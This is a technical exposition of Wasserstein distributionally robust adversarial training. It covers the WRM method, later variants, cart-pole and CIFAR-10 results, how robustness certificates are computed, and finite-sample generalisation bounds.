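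Much of the work on adversarial examples uses the maximum norm, but the theorem does not cover the squared maximum norm as a transport cost. That cost depends only on the pixel that has changed the most, so small changes to the other pixels don't affect it, and subtracting it adds no curvature in those directions. For this case, Sinha and colleagues offer a different search procedure, which they describe as a heuristic.

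### Why ReLU networks fall outside the theory

The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so no finite $L$ bounds the slope's rate of change, and no penalty $\gamma$ is large enough to guarantee that the penalised loss has a single peak. For example, two ReLU units can produce the loss $|z|$. For a data point at 0, the penalised loss $|z|-\gamma z^2$ then has peaks at $\pm 1/(2\gamma)$, which move closer together as $\gamma$ grows but never merge.

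The paper proves Lemma 2, the NP-hardness result for ReLU networks, with a separate argument adapted from work on network verification by Guy Katz and colleagues. The argument starts from the yes-or-no question of whether some perturbation, with each entry confined to a fixed interval, can raise the loss to at least $b$. Katz and colleagues showed how to encode 3-SAT in questions of this kind. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part conditions, and no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. A program that always found the worst perturbation would immediately answer the yes-or-no question, so finding the worst perturbation is at least as hard.

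This shows that some ReLU networks are hard to attack optimally, but not how hard typical trained ones are. The proof also concerns perturbations confined to a box, while WRM uses a penalty instead. Smoothness alone does not remove the difficulty, because a smooth curve can approximate a ReLU arbitrarily closely, with $L$ growing as the fit improves. The search becomes tractable when $\gamma$ is large compared with $L$.

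Sinha and colleagues therefore use exponential linear units, or ELUs, which equal $x$ for positive inputs and $e^x-1$ for negative ones. The two pieces meet at zero with slope 1, and the slope never changes faster than 1 per unit of input. Stacking layers with large weights can still make $L$ large for the whole network, but $L$ stays finite, so some penalty is high enough.

### Trying the method on small problems

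In their experiments, Sinha and colleagues run 15 ascent steps for each update. Each step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to the input, which explains most of the five- to tenfold increase in training time.

Their first experiment shows the effect of smoothness. They draw points in the plane from a normal distribution, delete those near a circle of radius $\sqrt2$ to leave a wide gap, and label the rest by whether they lie inside or outside the circle. They then train a network with hidden layers of four and two units to separate the classes. About 70% of the points are inside, so a robust classifier should place its boundary towards the outer edge of the gap, farther from the larger class. The boundary should also be round, because the data are distributed the same way in every direction.

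Ordinary training and training on fast-gradient perturbations both give lopsided boundaries. WRM with $\gamma=2$ pushes the boundary farther out. The boundary is also symmetric with ELU units, but it still has weak directions with ReLU units. For the ELU network, this penalty makes the search strongly concave over the training data. The comparison is a fair illustration of the theory, but it only shows pictures of one very small network and omits the stronger projected-gradient training.

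Another experiment applies the idea to control. In the cart-pole task, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and an episode ends after 400 steps or when the pole falls or the cart strays too far. The program learns by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Sinha and colleagues let an adversary alter the state that follows each action. In the version they ran, it replaces the next state $\hat s$ with the state $s$ that minimises $r(s)+\gamma\,c(s,\hat s)$, where the reward $r$ is highest when the pole is vertical. The program therefore trains on outcomes slightly worse than the physics would produce.

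They then tested it with the pole's mass or length changed by a factor of 2, or gravity changed by a factor of 5. The table gives mean episode lengths over 1,000 trials.

| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

With a lighter pole, a longer pole or weaker gravity, both programs reached 400 steps. Robust training brought large gains in the harder cases and did not reduce performance in the original environment, where the robust program learned faster. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the perturbations may encourage exploration. They compared the robust program only with one that had no robust training, because they found no natural equivalent of a fixed perturbation radius for this task. The results are also not covered by a certificate,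 because the altered constants do not correspond to any stated transport budget.

### A penalty or a fixed radius

Projected-gradient adversarial training, the method of Madry and colleagues, has the same outer loop as WRM, but its search looks for

$$\sup_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x+u,y).$$

Distance is free inside the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original, so the perturbed images tend to end up on its surface.

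WRM has no surface. At the maximum, the push from the loss and the pull from the penalty balance, so with squared distance

$$\|z^\star-z_0\|_2=\frac{\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z^\star)\|_2}{2\gamma}.$$

The penalised adversary moves an image far if the loss is steep where the image ends up, and barely at all if the loss is flat. To compare WRM with training against a fixed-radius adversary, Sinha and colleagues set the squared radius $\varepsilon^2$ equal to WRM's achieved robustness $\hat\rho$. Both adversaries then move images the same root-mean-square distance, if the fixed-radius adversary uses its full radius.

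Training with a fixed radius doesn't require the network to be smooth, but it isn't guaranteed to converge. WRM loses its guarantees once $\gamma$ is too low, and Sinha and colleagues say that it then becomes a heuristic like the others. In their tests it did well against small perturbations but fell behind against large ones. Later researchers who wanted robustness to larger attacks mostly gave up concavity and tried to improve the search for adversarial perturbations.

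### Learning the penalty during training

Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, start by observing that fixed-radius training is a special case of the Wasserstein problem under a suitable transport cost. They leave the cost unchanged up to $\varepsilon$ and make it infinite beyond. If the average budget is also $\varepsilon$, it never binds, because no image can move at a finite cost above $\varepsilon$. The worst distribution then moves each image to the worst point in its own ball.

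They next replace the infinite wall with a steep slope:

$$\hat c(x,x')=\begin{cases}c(x,x') & \text{if } c(x,x')<\varepsilon,\\ \varepsilon+\big(c(x,x')-\varepsilon\big)/\tau & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In their CIFAR-10 setting $\tau$ is about 0.016, so the penalty per unit of distance is roughly 64 times larger outside the ball than inside. An image can still cross the boundary if this increases the loss by more than it increases the penalty.

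The other change concerns the penalty, which WRM fixes in advance. Bui and colleagues adjust it after every batch:

$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta_\gamma\Big(\varepsilon-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\hat c(x_i^{a},x_i)\Big),$$

where $x_i^a$ is the perturbed version of $x_i$. If the adversary spends less than $\varepsilon$ on average, the penalty falls, and if it overspends, the penalty rises. In principle this restores the prescribed budget that Sinha and colleagues gave up. In practice, Bui and colleagues report that the penalty drifted to zero. By duality, an optimal penalty of zero would mean that the adversary had reached the highest possible loss with budget to spare. For a deep network and a search of ten steps, it is more likely that the search stopped early.

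They combined these changes with projected-gradient training and two methods derived from it, TRADES and MART. TRADES penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images, and MART gives more weight to images the network classifies with low confidence. They tested the models on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, allowing perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm. For a ResNet-18, a common image network, accuracy under attack rose from 42.5% to 44.8% with projected-gradient training, from 49.1% to 49.9% with TRADES and from 48.2% to 49.1% with MART. These tests used only 1,000 images, too few for a difference below one point to mean much. With a larger network and all 10,000 test images, the gains for projected-gradient training and TRADES were 0.9 and 0.6 points, so the improvement seems real but small.

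A larger radius does not account for the gain. The new method's perturbations averaged 0.034 in maximum norm instead of 0.031. When Bui and colleagues gave ordinary projected-gradient training a radius of 0.034, its accuracy rose by an average of 0.75 points over six attack strengths, compared with 3.08 for their method. Their most dramatic results need more caution. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, their version of TRADES kept 94.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.4, where the original kept 0.6%, but they tested only with projected gradient descent, and a single gradient attack can fail against a model that is not robust.

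WRM did badly in the same study. On CIFAR-10 it reached 39.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.7% on clean images, while projected-gradient training reached 42.5% and 86.4%. Lower penalties raised WRM's accuracy under attack to as much as 45.2%, but its clean accuracy then fell to 71.6%. The test was unfavourable to WRM because it used maximum-norm attacks, whereas WRM trains with Euclidean distance, and because the standard ResNet-18 has ReLU units. The results show how well WRM works as a general defence outside its theory, and have little bearing on the theory itself.

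### Searching a loss with many peaks

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that the theory covers too little to be useful for deep networks. They point out that known upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of AlexNet, an early image network, are around a million, and that bounding $L$, which concerns second derivatives, is usually even harder. A penalty high enough for such a bound would keep the perturbed images so close to the originals that training would hardly differ from ordinary training. But these bounds are loose, and the true curvature near the data can be far smaller. In practice, how low the penalty can go before the search stops being concave depends on the trained network.

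The paper's own method allows for many peaks and uses a property of the true worst case. If an adversary could lower the total squared distance by swapping the destinations of two examples, it is moving them further than necessary, because the losses at those destinations stay the same after the swap. The best adversary therefore leaves no swap that would lower the total, even among many examples at once. Mathematicians call this property cyclical monotonicity. It is central to a theorem by Yann Brenier on optimal transport, from which the paper takes its title.

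WRM runs its ascent on each example separately and can violate the property. The paper illustrates this in the plane with $\gamma=3$ and a loss with two peaks, of heights 200 and 500. From $(-1,1)$, the ascent ends near the lower peak, at $(2.17,1.98)$. From $(1,-1)$, it ends near the higher peak, at $(-3.96,-2.00)$. The squared distances add up to 36.6, and swapping the two destinations would reduce the total to 28.0. The swap would also raise the penalised loss of the point that starts at $(-1,1)$ from about 126 to about 415.

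Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, multi-start particle ascent, runs the usual ascent on a whole batch, lets every example move to the best endpoint any example in the batch has found, and repeats. In the planar example, both points would move to the higher peak. The second remedy trains another network to produce the perturbations. This network computes a convex function of its input, and the function's gradient gives each example's destination. Gradients of convex functions are cyclically monotone, so the network cannot waste transport in this way.

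The main test used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty of 30 and attacked within a Euclidean radius of 0.5. In the table, "single-start ascent" is WRM's search run with a penalty too low for WRM's guarantee to hold.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 0.20% | – |
| Single-start ascent | 90.08% | 48.86% | 1,320 |
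| Projected gradient | 90.05% | 50.26% | 659 |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 3,612 |
| Convex network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 4,037 |

The convex network scored 7.5 points higher than projected-gradient training and took about six times as long to train. It also beat two methods that add randomness to the adversary, so that each image becomes a distribution of perturbed versions. These reached 49.6% and 50.4% and took even longer. On CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer test sets with the same ten classes, the convex network did better than the other robust methods, though multi-start ascent came close. Ordinary training beat all the robust methods on both sets, with 87.1% against 82.6% on CIFAR-10.1.

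Reducing wasted transport probably explains only part of these gains. An adversary that never moves anything is cyclically monotone, so it wastes no transport, but it is useless for training. One of the randomised methods wasted about seven times as much transport as single-start ascent, yet produced a more robust model. In a regression problem with a one-dimensional perturbation, where single-start ascent provably wastes nothing, the multi-start version still did better. Sharing endpoints helps examples escape from low local maxima, and that benefit does not depend on transport geometry.

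The cart-pole results support the same conclusion. In this version, the adversary changes the pole's mass and length directly, episodes can last 1,000 steps, and the learning algorithm is different, so the numbers are not comparable with the earlier ones. With a heavy pole, the mean episode length was 179 steps after ordinary training, 279 with single-start ascent, 426 with multi-start ascent and 725 with the convex network. But in the original environment, the mean was only 186 steps after ordinary training, compared with 829 with the convex network. Much of the advantage therefore comes from learning the task better, and only some of it from resistance to changed physics.

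Neither study provides a certificate. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use the word "certifies" for the small gap between their accuracy under projected gradient descent and under AutoAttack, which is 0.4 points for the convex network and 3.55 for single-start ascent. The small gap is good evidence against gradient masking, but it doesn't prove a bound. They also show that multi-start ascent approaches the true maximum as the batch grows, if the data distribution has positive density everywhere, but this result gives no error bound for a batch of 256 images with 3,072 numbers each.

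A better search alone cannot close this gap, because any point the adversary finds gives a value at or below the surrogate loss, while the duality upper bound requires the surrogate loss itself or a value above it. The bound still holds for any weights, so one could train a smooth network with either newer method and then certify it at a penalty high enough for concavity. The concavity argument gives no such penalty for the ReLU networks common in this research.

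## Computing the certificate and extending it beyond the sample

Anyone who has a trained network's weights $\theta$ can compute a certificate for it, whatever training method produced the weights. The calculation needs one search per example, the same search that WRM runs during training but without the weight updates:

1. For each of the $n$ examples, find the worst perturbed input at the chosen penalty, $T_\gamma(\theta;z_i)=\arg\max_z\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)\}$.
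2. Average the transport costs of these moves to get the achieved robustness, $\hat\rho=\frac1n\sum_i c(T_\gamma(\theta;z_i),z_i)$.
3. Average the surrogate losses, $\bar\phi_\gamma=\frac1n\sum_i\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)$.
4. For any budget $\rho$, take $\gamma\rho+\bar\phi_\gamma$ as the bound on the worst average loss.

Only the last step involves $\rho$, so one pass over the data gives a bound for every budget.

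### A straight line above a curve

The certificate is one of the tangent lines from the duality argument. As a function of $\rho$, it has slope $\gamma$ and intercept $\bar\phi_\gamma$, and it is never below the true worst average loss $V(\rho)$.

The line touches the curve at $\hat\rho$. The perturbed inputs from step 1 form a distribution whose transport cost from the sample is at most $\hat\rho$. Their average loss is $\bar\phi_\gamma+\gamma\hat\rho$, because the surrogate is the loss minus the penalty. An adversary with budget $\hat\rho$ can therefore raise the average loss to the line's value at $\hat\rho$, so no smaller upper bound is valid there.

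In the toy case, with loss $z^2$ and one data point at 1, a penalty of 3 gives $\bar\phi_\gamma=1.5$ and $\hat\rho=0.25$. The certificate is $3\rho+1.5$, while the true worst loss is $(1+\sqrt\rho)^2$. The table compares the two and includes the certificates for two lower penalties.

| Budget $\rho$ | True worst loss | Bound, $\gamma=3$ | Bound, $\gamma=2$ | Bound, $\gamma=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
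| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 3.375 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 13.5 | 10 | 9 |

The line for $\gamma=3$ is 0.5 too high at a budget of 1 and 4.5 too high at a budget of 4. Repeating the calculation with a lower penalty moves the point of contact to a larger budget, and the penalty used for certification doesn't have to match the one used in training. But the penalty can't go below the level at which the search reliably finds the true maximum. Beyond the $\hat\rho$ for the lowest workable penalty, the certificate continues in a straight line while the true curve bends below it. If the loss can never exceed $M$, the certificate gives no useful bound once the line passes $M$, which happens at a budget of at most $M/\gamma$.

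### When the search stops short

An ascent that stops before the maximum gives a surrogate loss that is too low, and the line may then fall below the true curve. If the penalised loss is strongly concave, the slope at the stopping point limits the error. With squared distance as the cost, the maximum is higher than the value at the stopping point $\hat z$ by at most

$$\frac{\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta;\hat z)-2\gamma(\hat z-z_i)\|_2^2}{2(2\gamma-L)}.$$

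In the toy case, a search that never leaves the data point finds a value of 1 and a slope of 2. Here $L=2$, so the formula gives an error allowance of $4/8=0.5$, which is exactly the difference between 1 and the true surrogate loss of 1.5. Adding this allowance for each example makes the bound valid even after a rough search.

The allowance requires a reliable value of $L$. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking concavity approximately, by computing the second derivatives of the loss at each training example. In their main MNIST experiment, 98% of the training images satisfied the concavity condition. For the other 2%, the ascent may have missed a higher maximum. Even when an image passes, its curvature doesn't determine the curvature at the points an adversary might move it to. A strict certificate needs a bound on $L$ that holds for all inputs the adversary can reach. If the doubtful images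 are known, another option is to assign each of them the highest possible loss $M$, which raises the average by at most $0.02M$ if they make up 2% of the images.

### What holds for a given test set

The duality theorem applies to any reference distribution, including a set of $m$ test examples $z_1,\dots,z_m$. If $V_{\text{test}}(\rho)$ is the worst average loss within a budget $\rho$ of these examples, inequality (15) of Sinha and colleagues amounts to

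$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\ \sup_{z:\,c(z,z_j)\le\rho}\ell(\theta;z)\ \le\ V_{\text{test}}(\rho)\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_j).$$

The left side is the average loss under a pointwise adversary, the middle is the worst average loss under a distributional adversary, and the right side is the certificate. In the toy case with data points at 1 and 2, a budget of 1 and a penalty of 3, the three values are 6.5, about 6.66 and 6.75. Each inequality therefore makes the certificate a slightly looser bound on the loss under the pointwise adversary.

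This statement involves no probability and holds for any set of test examples, however they were chosen, even a single image. If the true label of a new image is unknown, the network's own prediction can take its place, and the inequality then limits how much an attacker can raise the loss measured against that prediction. This bound shows how sensitive the prediction is, but not whether it is right.

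The inequality applies only to the examples in the set. If a hospital certifies a network on last year's scans, the certificate guarantees nothing about next year's without a further argument about how the two sets of scans are related.

### From the training sample to the population

For new data, the quantity of interest is $V_0(\rho)$, the worst average loss within a budget $\rho$ of the true distribution $P_0$. Sinha and colleagues bound it by applying duality around $P_0$ itself:

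$$V_0(\rho)\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)].$$

The only unknown on the right is the population average of the surrogate loss, which the sample average estimates. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, so does the surrogate, and bounding the gap between the two averages is a standard problem. This doesn't require the sample to be close to $P_0$ in Wasserstein distance.

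Their Theorem 3 states that with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for all weights $\theta$, all budgets $\rho\ge0$ and all penalties $\gamma\ge0$ at once,

$$V_0(\rho)\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\bar\phi_\gamma+\epsilon_n(t).$$

The first two terms on the right are the certificate computed on the training set, and $\epsilon_n(t)$ accounts for the error in going from the sample to the population. Sinha and colleagues call the bound tight at $\rho=\hat\rho$ because the certificate there equals the worst average loss around the training sample. This tightness is relative to the sample, so the bound can still exceed the population's true worst case by $\epsilon_n(t)$ or more.

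The theorem has to hold for all weights at once because training chooses the weights using the same examples on which the surrogate loss is averaged. A network can memorise its training images and so have a low average loss on them, which is then weak evidence of its loss on new images.

### Covering numbers and the size of the error term

Proving a bound that holds for infinitely many networks at once requires a measure of how large the class of networks is. The usual method replaces the class with a finite list such that every network's loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a single entry on the list for every possible input. The length of the shortest such list is the covering number $N(\epsilon)$.

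If the average over $n$ examples misses its mean by a given amount with probability $e^{-s}$ for a single network, the probability that this happens for at least one of $N$ networks is at most $Ne^{-s}$. Setting $s=t+\log N$ keeps this bound at $e^{-t}$, and the error grows with the square root of $s/n$. The error therefore depends on $N$ only through its logarithm, but $N$ grows exponentially with the number of weights. Covering the interval from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 0.1 takes five points, so covering $k$ weights that each range over this interval, with the same tolerance for every weight, takes $5^k$ points, whose logarithm is about $1.6k$.

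To turn a list of weights into a list of losses, suppose that the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of change in the weights, and that no two permitted settings of the weights are more than $D$ apart. Then $N(\epsilon)\le(1+KD/\epsilon)^k$. With $M_0$ as a bound on the loss at one reference setting, the corollary to Theorem 3 gives

$$\epsilon_n(t)=b_1\sqrt{\frac{k\,(KD+M_0)}{n}}+b_2\,(KD+M_0)\sqrt{\frac tn}.$$

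The number of pixels doesn't appear in the error term. The error has the same form as in standard bounds for ordinary training, even though the adversary chooses from an infinite-dimensional set of distributions. Those standard bounds are also very loose for deep networks.

A rough calculation shows how loose the bound is. For a network with a million weights and 60,000 training images, with $b_1=b_2=1$ and the generous assumption that $KD+M_0=1$, the first term alone is about 4.1, even though the loss can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take 100 million images. For a deep network $K$ can be large, because a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through the later ones. The theorem also leaves $b_1$ and $b_2$ unspecified, so nobody can compute the error term from the theorem alone.

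Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that covering numbers can become "prohibitively large for deep networks" and that such a guarantee may not be enough where security is essential. They value the guarantee as assurance that the procedure works given enough data, and suggest that bounds based on classification margins could replace the covering argument.

Their plots of the certificate omit the error term. For a synthetic dataset and for MNIST, they compare the line computed on the training data with the worst loss on test data. They trace the test curve by attacking the test examples at a range of penalties and recording the average transport cost and resulting loss. The line stays above the curve and nearly touches it around $\hat\rho$.

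This is good evidence that the certificate carried over to new data in these experiments, but it is not a proof. Without $\epsilon_n$, nothing guarantees that a line computed on training images lies above a curve computed on test images, and for a badly overfitted network it might not. The test curve can also be too low at small penalties, where the ascent may fail to find the strongest attack. Computing the line on the test images would remove the first problem, because inequality (15) would then apply.

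### Whether the achieved robustness carries over

Theorem 4 concerns a different quantity, the average distance that the penalised adversary moves the data. It compares $\hat\rho_n(\theta)$, measured on the training sample, with its population value $\rho_0(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[c(T_\gamma(\theta;Z),Z)]$. For bounded inputs and $\gamma>L$, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

$$\sup_\theta\,|\hat\rho_n(\theta)-\rho_0(\theta)|\ \le\ 4B\sqrt{\frac{t+\log N_\Theta(r)}{n}}.$$

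Here $N_\Theta(r)$ is the number of weight settings needed for every permitted setting to lie within distance $r$ of at least one of them. The constant $B$ is $M/\gamma$ if the loss lies between 0 and $M$ and changes at a bounded rate as the input moves. A second version of the theorem covers transport costs that change at a bounded rate.

The proof relies on strong concavity, which makes the adversary's choice stable. If the weights move by one unit, the worst perturbed input moves by at most $L_{z\theta}/(\gamma-L)$, where $L_{z\theta}$ bounds how fast the input gradient changes with the weights. Networks with nearly equal weights therefore have nearly equal transport costs, so a finite list of networks can represent all of them. As $\gamma$ approaches $L$, the adversary's choice becomes less stable, so $r$ has to shrink and the list has to grow.

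Theorem 3 does not need this stability. It holds for any bounded loss and any penalty, and concavity matters only for computing the surrogate. Theorem 4 shows that, if $n$ is large enough, the budget at which the certificate is tight on the training set is close to the corresponding budget on new data. It does not bound the loss, but it does imply that $\hat\rho_n$ is positive for large samples unless the loss is completely flat around almost every input.

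For a deep network, this bound is as vacuous as the one in Theorem 3. The achieved robustness cannot exceed $M/\gamma$, so the theorem is uninformative unless $n$ is more than 16 times $\log N_\Theta(r)$, which grows in proportion to the number of weights. In practice, one can run the same searches on test images and measure their transport cost.

### Making the radius shrink with the sample

Much of the later statistical work uses Wasserstein balls for another purpose. Instead of protecting against an attacker, the ball protects against the accident of having drawn an unrepresentative sample. The aim is a radius $\rho_n$ that shrinks as data accumulate but still guarantees

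$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta;Z)]\ \le\sup_{P:\,W(P,\widehat P_n)\le\rho_n}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

The left side is the ordinary average loss on new data, with no adversary. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn obtained this guarantee in 2015 by making the ball large enough to contain $P_0$, which needs a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$ for data with $d>2$ dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and $60{,}000^{-1/784}$ is about 0.986, so using all 60,000 training images would reduce the radius by only 1.4% compared with using a single image. Halving the radius would take $2^{784}$ times as many images, an example of the curse of dimensionality. The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that the rate essentially can't be improved if the ball must contain $P_0$, but that the guarantee doesn't require the ball to contain it.

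Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for a broad class of losses, with an additional error of order $1/n$. The key step concerns a single loss function. If the data distribution satisfies

$$W_p(Q,P_0)\le\sqrt{\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q,P_0)}\quad\text{for every distribution }Q,$$

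then with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ the sample average falls short of the true average by no more than a Wasserstein adversary of radius $\sqrt{\tau t/n}$ could shift it. The condition says that a distribution can be far from $P_0$ in transport distance only if it also differs greatly in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which makes it very unlikely to turn up as a sample. For $p=1$, every distribution on a bounded set meets the condition, with $\tau$ equal to twice the squared diameter of the set.

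For 28-by-28 images with pixels between 0 and 1, the diameter is 28, so $\tau=1{,}568$. With 60,000 images and 99% confidence, the radius for one fixed loss function is about 0.35. But a guarantee for all the networks that training might produce again needs a covering number, this time of the set of weights. Gao's formula becomes

$$\rho_n=\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,(t+\log N_\Theta(1/n))}{n}}.$$

For a million weights confined to a set of diameter 1, the standard estimate of the covering number gives a radius of about 550. An adversary with that radius could turn any image into any other, since no two images are more than 28 apart. The bound still depends on the number of weights, though no longer on the dimension of the images.

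Gao also uses a finer measure of complexity, which removes the dependence on dimension for some linear and kernel models. The only neural network among the examples has two layers, smooth activations and perpendicular first-layer weight vectors of length 1. The radius for this network grows with the square root of the number of hidden units, and the constants depend on properties of the data distribution that are hard to know. None of this gives a usable number for a deep network. Even a usable number would bound only the ordinary loss, because Gao's result addresses sampling error instead of robustness.

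### Exact bounds and networks with ReLU units

*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes the extra error of order $1/n$. It shows that, with high probability, the robust loss on the training sample is itself an upper bound on the true loss, at a radius that avoids the curse of dimensionality. The result can also cover a shift in the data between training and use. It needs restrictive conditions, including squared Euclidean cost and differentiable losses, which rule out ReLU networks.

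Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, removed these conditions. They require a bounded and closed set of possible inputs, a continuous transport cost, and a family of continuous losses that isn't too complex. ReLU networks with bounded weights qualify. The infinite price on label changes doesn't, because the theorem assumes finite costs, so for classification they charge a finite amount for each changed label. With $\mathcal F$ for the family of losses and $M$ for the largest absolute loss in it, the main theorem says that if

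$$\rho>\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n>\frac{16(\alpha+\beta)^2}{\rho_{\mathrm{crit}}^2},$$

then with high probability the worst average loss around the sample at budget $\rho$ is at least the true average loss, for every model in the family.

The critical radius $\rho_{\mathrm{crit}}$ is the budget at or above which the problem can degenerate, meaning that some model's robust loss equals its maximum loss. To compute it, one finds the average transport cost, for each model, of moving every example to the nearest input with the highest possible loss, then takes the lowest of these averages. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on $M$, on an integral $\mathcal I$ of the square root of the log covering number, and on $\lambda_{\mathrm{low}}$, a lower bound on the best penalty in the duality formula that holds for every model in the family and every budget up to $\rho_{\mathrm{crit}}/4$.

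One step in the proof shows that, for budgets $\rho$ between $\alpha/\sqrt n$ and roughly $\rho_{\mathrm{crit}}/4$, the worst average loss around the sample at budget $\rho$ bounds the worst average loss around $P_0$ at the smaller budget $\rho-\alpha/\sqrt n$. The guarantee against an adversary therefore extends from the sample to the population with a slightly smaller perturbation and no term added to the loss.

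For a deep network, the constants in the theorem make the required sample very large. Le and Malick estimate $\lambda_{\mathrm{low}}$ only for linear and logistic regression, and for logistic regression the estimate falls exponentially as the data and weights grow. But $\lambda_{\mathrm{low}}$ is at most $4M/\rho_{\mathrm{crit}}$, because losses in the family differ by at most $2M$ between inputs. Substituting this bound into their formulas for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shows that $n$ must exceed about $20{,}000\,(\mathcal I/M)^2$. Since $\mathcal I$ grows with the square root of the number of weights, the theorem can require thousands of examples per weight. Le and Malick list the constants as a limitation, and suggest that considering only the models that training reaches could sharpen them.

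Le and Malick describe the earlier work of Yang An and Rui Gao (2021) as the only other treatment of non-smooth losses. That work covers piecewise smooth losses but leaves its approximation constants in abstract form, so it doesn't provide a number for a deep network either. Le and Malick's guarantee holds for ReLU networks, but using it requires computing the robust loss on the sample, and no efficient exact method exists for these networks.

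### Results from 2026 for a fixed adversary

An attacker doesn't become weaker because the defender has collected more data. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, therefore keep the budget $r$ fixed, as Theorem 3 does. They compare the best robust loss attainable on the population, $V^\ast$, with the best attainable on the sample, $V^\ast_n$. For losses between 0 and $\beta$ that change at a bounded rate as the input moves, they show that

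$$\Pr\big(V^\ast-V^\ast_n\ \ge\ 2D_n+\epsilon\big)\ \le\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\epsilon^2n}{\beta^2}\right),$$

with the same limit for a deviation in the other direction. They also show that the best model for the sample is nearly the best for the population.

Birrell and Shen's main advance is to cover more kinds of adversary. Earlier theorems covered transport costs that are powers of a distance. Theirs also allow costs that are zero within a fixed radius and then rise steeply, similar to the cost Bui and colleagues use in training. Another theorem covers adversaries who both move the examples and give more weight to the most damaging ones.

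With $\beta=1$, 60,000 examples and 99% confidence, $\epsilon$ is only about 0.006. The other term, $D_n$, is again the obstacle. It measures the complexity of the whole class of networks and tends to zero under suitable assumptions, but the general inequality doesn't give its value for a particular deep network. The result about the best model also assumes that training finds a minimiser or comes close to one, which nobody can verify for a deep network.

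Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study the lowest error that any classifier could achieve against an adversary. This error depends on the data and the adversary, and it may be lower than any network can achieve. They prove two central limit theorems, which describe how an estimate of this error varies across large samples. One centres the estimate on its own expected value, and the other centres it on the population value but requires smoothing the problem first. They also derive bounds on generalisation error for this idealised model. These results could help researchers judge how much robustness a dataset permits, but they don't provide a certificate for a trained network.

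### Using images held back from training

All the bounds for whole families of networks pay for the fact that training has seen the data. A test set that played no part in training avoids this cost, because the weights are already fixed when the test examples are drawn. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $M$ and the $m$ test examples are independent draws from $P_0$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, then combines with duality to bound the population's worst average loss. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

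$$V_0(\rho)\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_j)+M\sqrt{\frac{t}{2m}}.$$

The bound contains no covering number. With 10,000 test images and 99% confidence, the last term is about $0.015M$. If the user tries 20 penalties and keeps the best line, it rises only to about $0.02M$. The result is usable for a deep network, provided the surrogate losses are exact or overestimated.

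The guarantee applies to one finished network and does not explain why training succeeded. It fails if the developer used the test images to choose between networks, or if the images met in use come from a distribution that differs from the test distribution by more than the budget $\rho$ covers.

The value of $M$ also matters. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It has no general upper limit, so $M$ depends on the network and may be large. But the certificate can use a different loss from training, such as one minus the probability of the correct label. This loss always lies between 0 and 1, so $M$ is 1. It is also smooth for an ELU network, but it has its own constant $L$, so the penalty must be checked separately to make sure it is high enough.

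## What a bound on average loss says about individual errors

The certificate bounds the worst-case average loss, but people who use a classifier usually want to know how many of its answers an attacker can make wrong. If the loss is cross-entropy, a short calculation converts the bound on average loss into a bound on the fraction of wrong answers.

### From average loss to error rate

If a network gives the correct label probability $q$, the cross-entropy is $-\ln q$. When the network chooses a different label, that label has a probability of at least $q$. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so $q$ is at most ½. Every misclassified input therefore has a loss of at least $\ln 2\approx0.693$. Since no loss is negative, it follows that

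$$\text{error rate}\ \le\ \frac{\text{average loss}}{\ln 2}.$$

This holds for any distribution, including the worst one within the budget. If the certificate for a test set is 0.1 at budget $\rho$, the distributional adversary can't raise the error rate above $0.1/0.693\approx14.4\%$, and a pointwise adversary with radius $\sqrt\rho$ can't cause errors on more than 14.4% of the test images. A certificate of $\ln 2$ or more allows an error rate of 100%, so it gives no information about errors.

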